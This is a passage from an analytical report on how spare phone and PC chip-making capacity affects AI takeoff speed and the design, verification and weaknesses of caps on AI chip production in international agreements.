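In 2023, Shulman said salaries at a lab like DeepMind were still larger than the cost of compute for experiments, which suggests an exponent below 0.5, but spending on compute was rising much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI labs often use a large part of their compute for experiments, so an exponent of 0.5 or somewhat more seems reasonable for research led by humans.

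Budget shares are a poor guide to a takeoff, when AI could make research labour extremely plentiful. The result then depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and a lab with few chips can make up for it with more thinking. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the whole. A standard formula for research output from compute *C* and labour *L* is:

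**research = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. The table starts with equal amounts of both inputs and assumes that AI multiplies research labour by 100. The last two columns show how much more research the lab gets if it then adds compute for experiments.

| Elasticity | 100× labour, same compute | Then 1.5× compute | Then 7.5× compute |
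|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2× | 1.5× | 7.0× |
| 1 (square root) | 10× | 1.2× | 2.7× |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30× | 1.04× | 1.3× |

If compute and labour are complements, 100 times as much labour only doubles research speed, and extra chips then help almost in proportion to their number. If they are substitutes, that much labour already makes research 30 times faster, and the extra chips hardly matter. So the spare wafers would be most valuable if software alone couldn't produce a rapid takeoff.

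The evidence doesn't settle which case is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity with two models. Compute and labour were substitutes under one model and complements under the other. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also describes the evidence on compute as mixed.

How much the spare capacity would speed up takeoff depends heavily on how large experiments have to be. Better ideas and more careful planning can make up for a shortage of chips if researchers can test their ideas on small models. But when an idea may fail at large scale, researchers have to test it at close to full size, however carefully they plan. Shulman accepts that experiments on very large models would be expensive and expects AI to rely more on small networks and on maths and programming problems.

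Shulman also argues that part of measured software progress comes from growth in compute, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. Estimates that credit all of this progress to human effort therefore understate how much research depends on chips. This also weakens the case for a takeoff driven by software alone, because the historical figures for *r* come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to such a takeoff.

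Davidson included this limit in the 2023 model, but still expected less than a year to pass between AI that matches human professionals at all cognitive tasks and AI that far exceeds them. That expectation relied on a judgement of how strong the limit is, and more recent theoretical work hasn't measured it either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves it out of its model.

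Two further effects push the exponent in opposite directions. Once AI does the research, the same chips supply both the labour and the experiments, so doubling the chips doubles both inputs and moves the exponent towards 1 whatever the elasticity. But doubling the research effort less than doubles progress, because some projects duplicate others and some have to wait for earlier results. Davidson ranks the size of this penalty third among the factors that determine takeoff speed. An exponent of 0.5 is probably a little low for a takeoff, but the penalty makes 1 unlikely.

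### Using the headroom before AI automates research

If AI companies take over phone and PC wafers before AI automates research, they can't do it again afterwards, when a sudden increase in chips might have more effect. The *Takeoff speeds report* similarly argues that one sure way to prevent a sudden hundredfold increase in the size of training runs is to scale them up earlier, so that no room is left.

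Suppose AI automates research at the end of year 3. In one case, AI's share of wafers rises from 12% to 90% over those three years. In the other, it stays at 12% until research is automated, then rises to 90% within a year.

| End of year | Installed stock, early diversion | Installed stock, late diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 | 11 |
| 4 | 87 | 54 |
| 5 | 154 | 122 |

*Multiples of AI compute output in year 0, with no chips retired.*

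With late diversion, the stock grows fivefold in the first year of the takeoff, which makes research about 2.3 times as fast on the square-root assumption. With early diversion, the stock only doubles and research becomes 1.4 times as fast. But the early case has more compute at every date, so AI would probably automate research sooner than year 3. Using the headroom early therefore makes a takeoff more gradual but brings it forward. Davidson raises the concern that earlier AI leaves less time for safety work and other preparations.

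The world has so far been much closer to the early case, since most of the 2023 headroom was gone by 2026. If SemiAnalysis's forecast for N3 is right, the headroom will be about 1.8× in 2027, enough to make research 1.3 times as fast. The decline could be smaller, because AI companies still had 6× headroom in 2026 if packaging limits held accelerators to 15% of wafers.

However, the late case exaggerates what AI companies have given up, because shortages of packaging and memory would have prevented a 7.5-fold rise in accelerator output within a year.

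Diverted wafers would also arrive too late to matter much in a very fast takeoff. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and AI companies get every available wafer from the first day. The extra accelerators start to ship after about six months. With a headroom of 2.6×, they add roughly 30% to the installed stock by the end of the year, and research becomes about 14% faster. In a three-year takeoff, which is Davidson's median, companies would have time to use most of the headroom.

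### Compute that AI companies already have

The case for paying less attention to headroom is that AI companies have other ways to increase research compute, starting with the chips they already own. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 Google and Meta used only about 30% of their AI chips to develop advanced AI. Most of the others ran systems that recommend content to users. Moving all the other chips to research would multiply research compute by 3.3, about as much as the whole 2026 headroom, without waiting for factories to make more chips.

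They would have to give up a lot of revenue to do this, so a partial move is more likely. Moving half of the other chips would multiply research compute by 2.2 and make research about 1.5 times as fast. A company that already concentrates on research has fewer other chips to move. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, the leading company could turn off its services to customers and raise its compute for experiments from 35% to 55% of the total, or by a factor of 1.6. This is slightly more than the 2026 headroom on N3.

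A single company can also gain chips at its competitors' expense. Dean expects the leading company's share of the world's AI compute to rise about fourfold between early 2025 and the end of 2027. On the square-root assumption, this would double its research speed, though other companies would have fewer chips. The leading company's share matters for takeoff because, as Davidson and colleagues argue, the company with the most chips and the best algorithms would lead a takeoff driven by software.

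Better algorithms could also outweigh the remaining headroom. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency improves about 3× a year. At that rate, software gains match a 7.5× increase in chips in 22 months, a 2.6× increase in 10 months and a 1.5× increase in just over four months. In 2023, Davidson assumed more cautiously that the algorithms relevant to human-level AI double in efficiency every 2.5 years. The same gains would then take about 7, 3.5 and 1.5 years. The remaining headroom is a minor addition to normal progress on the faster estimate, but still substantial on the slower one.

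Software progress isn't a complete alternative to more chips, because it may depend on experiments that need compute. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider plausible, AI rapidly improves its own software until effective compute has grown about 1,000-fold, then progress slows until better chips and new factories arrive. Diverted wafers could ease the slowdown within about a year, well before any new factory. But a headroom of 2.6× to 3.6× would supply only 14–19% of another 1,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, so most of the slowdown would remain.

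## What the spare capacity means for caps on AI chip production

Governments could slow AI by capping how many AI chips factories make. But if a cap covers only AI chips, phone and PC lines keep running, and TSMC could switch them to accelerators if the cap ended or a country broke it. For example, if a cap holds AI to 10% of 3.3 million leading-edge wafers a year, switching another 1.5 million wafers would raise AI chip output to 5.5 times the capped level. Shortages of packaging and memory would slow the switch, though less than they would have in 2025, because a strict cap would leave many packaging and memory lines idle. Published proposals would help inspectors notice a switch, but those that cap production don't limit phone and PC capacity.

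### What a cap could count

A cap could apply to finished accelerators, the wafers used for them, all leading-edge capacity, or packaging and memory. The last column of the table gives the time between the first sign of a switch and the first extra accelerators.

| Limit on | What inspectors count | Where they count it | Effect on phones and PCs | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Chips, or their total processing performance | Packaging and test plants | Leaves them more wafers | Almost none |
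| Wafers for AI | Wafers started with accelerator masks | TSMC, Samsung and Intel factories | Leaves them more wafers | 5–7 months |
| All leading-edge capacity | EUV machines, or wafers of every kind | ASML and the chip factories | Limits them directly | None, because a switch wouldn't break the cap |
| Packaging or HBM | CoWoS wafers or HBM stacks | Packaging firms and the three HBM makers | Small | About two months |

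If a cap counted accelerators, companies would benefit from making bigger ones, and TSMC is already developing packages almost three times the current size. Counting processing performance avoids this. The usual measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

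A cap on wafers gives more warning, because inspectors can see which masks a factory is using months before the chips are finished. But a fixed number of wafers provides more compute every year as chip designs improve. If compute per wafer grows 1.35× a year, as Dean assumed, the compute produced under the cap would double in 2.3 years.

A fixed limit on performance prevents that growth but increases the spare capacity. After five years of the same improvement, AI companies would need only 74,000 wafers to make the compute that once took 330,000. If total output stayed at 3.3 million wafers and AI could take up to 90% of them, AI companies could then increase their wafer use 40-fold, compared with 9-fold at the start.

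Total capacity is the easiest thing to count, because the world has only a few hundred EUV machines, compared with millions of AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a hypothetical system in which companies account for every cutting-edge chipmaking machine and inspectors search for undeclared ones. However, a cap on total capacity would still let AI companies go from 10% to 90% of the wafers. If AI uses 330,000 wafers, governments would have to cut total production to 660,000 to ensure that AI's use could at most double. Phones, PCs and other products would then lose almost nine-tenths of their leading-edge wafers.

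### How much output could rise if a cap failed

Suppose factories make 3.3 million N5 and N3 wafers a year, about as many as in the year to August 2025, and a cap gives AI companies 10% of them. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the rate Patel estimates for Rubin, those 330,000 wafers make about 6 GW of AI compute a year. If the cap fails and TSMC switches another 1.5 million wafers a year to AI, those wafers add about 27 GW a year. AI's share rises to 55%, which leaves all other products with about half the wafers they had.

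In computing power, 27 GW of Rubins is about 55 million H100-equivalents. The whole world had roughly 40 million at the end of 2026.

The 27 GW is an upper bound at this rate because it assumes that every diverted wafer can make Rubins and that there is enough packaging and memory for them. The table shows how much some of these limits matter.

| Limit taken into account | Extra AI compute |
|---|---|
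| None | 27 GW a year |
| Most of the diverted wafers are N5 | 20 GW a year |
| Packaging stays at its 2026 capacity | 21 GW a year |
| Only the first twelve months count | 14 GW |
| All three | about 8 GW |

*Gigawatts of Rubin chips, or older chips with the same computing power.*

The N5 figure assumes that TSMC diverts N5 and N3 wafers in the proportions it sold them in 2025, when 63% were N5. TSMC can't make Rubins from an N5 wafer, and the Blackwells it can make from one provide about 0.6 times as much computing power. The packaging figure assumes ten Rubins per CoWoS wafer. With its 2026 capacity, TSMC could then package the chips allowed under the cap and 7.5 million of the 9.6 million extra Rubins. The first-year figure is half the annual one because the first extra accelerators take about six months to ship.

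Adding even 8 GW in the first year would more than double the 6 GW that the cap allowed. The gigawatt figures could also be too low, since older chips seem to need fewer wafers per gigawatt. The 5.5-fold increase in wafers doesn't depend on the number of wafers needed per gigawatt.

A country that wanted to break the cap would also need control of the factories. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, puts 92% of leading-edge logic production in Taiwan. The United States could switch the production lines on its own territory to AI chips, but it would need Taiwan's cooperation for most of the 1.5 million wafers and South Korea's for most of the memory. China would find it even harder. A sudden breach by one country is therefore less likely than a switch after the agreement has collapsed or expired.

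### Are packaging and memory better places to apply a cap?

According to Epoch AI, AI companies used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, so a cap on either would affect few consumer products. Anyone breaching the cap would also seem to have little spare capacity to divert, since moving the remaining 10% to AI would raise AI chip output by only about a ninth.

Both industries are also highly concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* measures concentration with an index that reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC has about 90% of the market. HBM, whose market is split among SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, scores 4,174.

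This is a good argument for a cap that stops AI chip production from growing. It is a weaker argument for a cap that cuts production, because the packaging lines already exist. A limit of 330,000 wafers is about half the lowest estimate of the number used for accelerators in 2026. The chips made from those wafers would need about a fifth of TSMC's packaging capacity for that year. The idle machines, unless removed, could package more than three-quarters of the accelerators in a full switch.

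Rival packaging firms, such as ASE, Amkor and Intel, matter less, at least at first. If they have about 10% of the market, their 2026 capacity could package roughly 3 GW of Rubins a year. But packaging all 27 GW would take about 80,000 CoWoS wafers a month. TSMC took two years to add about 55,000 a month, so rivals expanding at the same pace would need about three years, as long as it takes to build a new chip factory. A cap on packaging could delay a breach by years if it also covered packaging machines, but by much less if it covered only their output.

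Memory makers can switch production between HBM and the ordinary DRAM in phones and PCs, so HBM poses a problem similar to that of processor wafers. The 9.6 million extra Rubins would need about 22 billion gigabits of HBM, and the 2.1 million allowed under the cap would need 5 billion. Demand for HBM in 2026 was about 35 billion gigabits, so production lines that could meet that demand could make enough for both.

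Memory makers would keep those lines running under a cap, probably to make ordinary DRAM. To break the cap, they would have to take those wafers back from phones and PCs, and they would also need the machines that stack the dies. Those machines are therefore a better target for a cap than memory wafers.

Companies could also design chips that need neither CoWoS nor HBM. Gaming GPUs, for example, use ordinary graphics memory. Such chips would be less efficient for large models because data moves more slowly between them, but a cap on HBM would give companies a strong reason to improve them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that if people could train AI on large pools of gaming GPUs, verification would become much harder and could threaten privacy, but they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a large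 pool.

### What published proposals would limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only two of the proposals, both from 2025, include caps on chip production. The comparison has no category for limits on production lines for phone and PC chips, and the paper's analysis excludes consumer GPUs and ordinary processors.

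**MIRI's draft agreement.** The more detailed of the two comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could limit total yearly production of AI chips. The draft gives no number, but the limit should let owners replace ageing chips and allow "modest expansion for approved applications". If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents and they last four or five years, replacing them takes 8 to 10 million a year. The 6 GW in the example above would provide about 12 million, so a cap at that level would be roughly what MIRI has in mind.

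The limit's stated purpose is to stop a country from building up enough production capacity to break out of the agreement quickly. But the limit applies to AI chips made, and the same article lets members trade other advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, without restriction. An EUV machine can make either kind of chip. A member could freely buy more of these machines for phone chips if the treaty's technical annex classified machines by their current use. Classifying them by what they can make would require the consent of both the United States and China for every sale of a leading-edge machine.

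Monitoring has a similar gap. Inspectors would watch factories that make or could make AI chips, which seems to include TSMC's phone lines. But they can stop monitoring a factory once it has been repurposed under supervision, even though a line switched from accelerators to phone chips can switch back within months. The technical annex could close this gap by requiring continued inspection of every line at N5 or newer.

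Scher and colleagues accept some risk of a quick breakout to keep the benefits of existing AI. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They also consider banning all new AI chips, with inspectors checking that factories make only other kinds. That would stop AI chip production while the ban lasted, but the same phone and PC lines could still be switched to AI chips afterwards.

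**National quotas.** The other proposal with a cap, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), suggests quotas for high-performance AI chips. Chip-producing countries would agree on the total and divide it among their manufacturers, which would need licences to produce above set thresholds. The proposal is modelled on OPEC's oil quotas and the yearly limits that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its licence or its access to chipmaking machines.

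Chipmakers would also record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipments. If the ledger included phone wafers, inspectors could detect a switch from phone chips to AI chips as soon as it began. A separate register would track EUV machines and the equipment for making HBM and CoWoS packages. The register is close to what a cap on packaging would need, but Al Ramiah and colleagues would use it to stop companies diverting machines, and their quotas cover only AI chips.

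**Inspections without a cap.** Scher and Thiergart propose ways to check an agreement and leave the choice of limits to governments. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and stock checks to confirm that a factory has the capacity it claims and isn't making unauthorised chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in under a year, partly because fewer than 20 factories matter for AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), also includes factory inspections and production tracking but no production cap. Either system could help detect a switch to AI chips, but neither would reduce the number of lines that TSMC could switch.

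*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists stronger options. Inspectors could enforce a maximum number of chips or allow a factory to make only authorised designs. Under the second rule, they could also lock away or destroy the masks for accelerators, so a country breaking the agreement would first have to make new ones. The paper also lists shutting down whole factories, which outsiders could verify from satellite images and electricity use. Only a shutdown would remove the convertible capacity itself, but it would also stop those factories from making phone and PC chips.

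Most proposals from 2026 focus on other kinds of limit. Continuations' blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* calls for the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. That would be easier to check than chip production, but companies could stockpile chips and install them later. Each gigawatt also provides more computing power every year as chips become more efficient. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

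*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses production controls modelled on the manufacturing rules for medicines. It rates production monitoring and limits on equipment as possible now, and comprehensive production controls as possible in the near term.

Political support is a bigger obstacle than inspection. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that the two countries might not be able to agree on a verifiable limit.

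### Why production is still a practical place to set limits

Existing chips are much harder to track than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data in which researchers could identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but had located the data centres for only 15% of them. They think outsiders could still find most data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller ones would be much harder to detect. New accelerators, by contrast, all come from a few factories. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also describes production as considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

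The same concentration makes a switch hard to hide. Diverting 1.5 million wafers would halve the supply for phones, PCs and other products, so customers would notice even if inspectors didn't. Other countries would find it harder to respond in time, because the extra accelerators would ship in 5–7 months and sanctions might take longer than that to work. Scher and colleagues would allow members to go further and disrupt a dangerous project, while Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze how to respond to a violation.

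### What a cap would cost consumers

A cap on accelerators or AI wafers would probably make phones and PCs cheaper, because AI companies would compete for fewer wafers and less memory. It would hurt AI users, the companies that sell AI, and TSMC, which earns higher margins on AI chips.

Reducing the spare capacity itself would hurt consumers far more. Phone and PC makers could move their chips to older processes, but buyers would get slower devices with shorter battery life. This would also add less security than it seems to, because phone lines at 7 nm could still make useful AI chips. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, has about a third of the 16-bit speed of an H100. MIRI's draft classes any chip made at 28 nm or better as advanced, but few governments would accept a limit on all production at those nodes.

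Governments could still reduce the risk without taking wafers away from phones. They could remove idle packaging machines, keep accelerator masks under seal and inspect phone lines continuously. Together, these measures could make a switch to AI chips take years instead of months, though it would still be possible.

### Deciding which chips count

Modern phone and PC processors also contain units for running AI, so a cap needs a definition that separates them from accelerators. Scher and colleagues say there is no clear line between them. In data centres, their draft avoids the problem by requiring monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, whatever chips it uses. A production cap can't work that way, because inspectors at a factory have to decide whether a chip counts before anyone has connected it to others. Today they could look for large amounts of HBM and specialised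 matrix-multiplication units, but designs will change.

A numerical definition has problems too. For forecasting, Dean counts a chip as relevant to AI if it has a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density (TPP per square millimetre) of at least 4. An H100 has a density of 19.4, so a 200 mm² die with the same density would have a TPP of just under 3,900. A company could make four of these dies instead of one H100, and none would count towards a cap that used Dean's definition.

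Removing the minimum TPP would close this loophole but could catch phones. Suppose a 100 mm² phone processor does 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 320 and its density is 3.2, already close to the threshold. A wafer with 580 working processors would have the raw performance of about 12 H100s, about a third of what a wafer of Rubins provides. Training a large model on those phones would be hard, because they have little memory and slow connections to one another. A good definition would therefore also need to cover memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips, and regulators would have to update it often.

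### Chips made outside the agreement

If China stayed outside a cap, its production would matter more as other countries reduced theirs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites estimates that US firms would make at least 20 times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms in 2025 and at least 50 times as much in 2026. With 2026 production at about 24 million H100-equivalents, Chinese firms would have made at most half a million, or about 4% of the 12 million a year that a 6 GW cap would allow.

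China would therefore need 25 times its 2026 output to match the capped countries. Reaching that level would take about three and a half years at 2.5× a year, the recent growth rate of world production. Chinese factories may not be able to grow that fast. The Council on Foreign Relations describes SMIC, China's leading foundry, as stuck at 7 nm because of export controls. The Council estimates that, even under very aggressive assumptions about production, Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

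A cap without China might therefore hold for a few years if export controls on chipmaking machines also held. Its members could respond to Chinese growth by raising the cap and quickly converting phone lines to make AI chips. Although spare capacity makes a cap more vulnerable to a breach, in this case it would protect the countries that kept to the cap. MIRI's draft avoids the problem of Chinese growth outside the cap by making China a founding member, and would deny AI chips and the machines for making them to countries that stayed out.

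### What happens when a cap ends

Even if nobody breaks the cap, the same spare capacity could let AI compute rise suddenly when the cap ends. If the cap holds AI to 330,000 wafers for five years and factories don't expand, AI companies could then use nine times as many wafers before reaching a 90% share of capacity. If total capacity instead keeps growing 15% a year, they could use 18 times as many. The increase would probably be closer to ninefold, because AI has driven most of TSMC's recent growth and phone companies wouldn't pay for as many new factories.

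Research could then speed up abruptly, although the cap would have left AI companies with less compute in the meantime. Idle packaging lines from 2026 could handle about 4.5 times the capped output almost immediately. If governments had removed those lines, packaging capacity would have to grow from a much lower level. A ninefold increase would take almost three years at 2.2× a year, TSMC's average rate over 2024 and 2025.

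Governments could also raise the cap in steps. If they let AI wafers grow 1.5× a year, AI companies would take more than five years to reach a 90% share. But the steps work only while the agreement is in force. If it collapsed, how fast AI chip production rose would depend mainly on how much packaging and HBM equipment was still in place.
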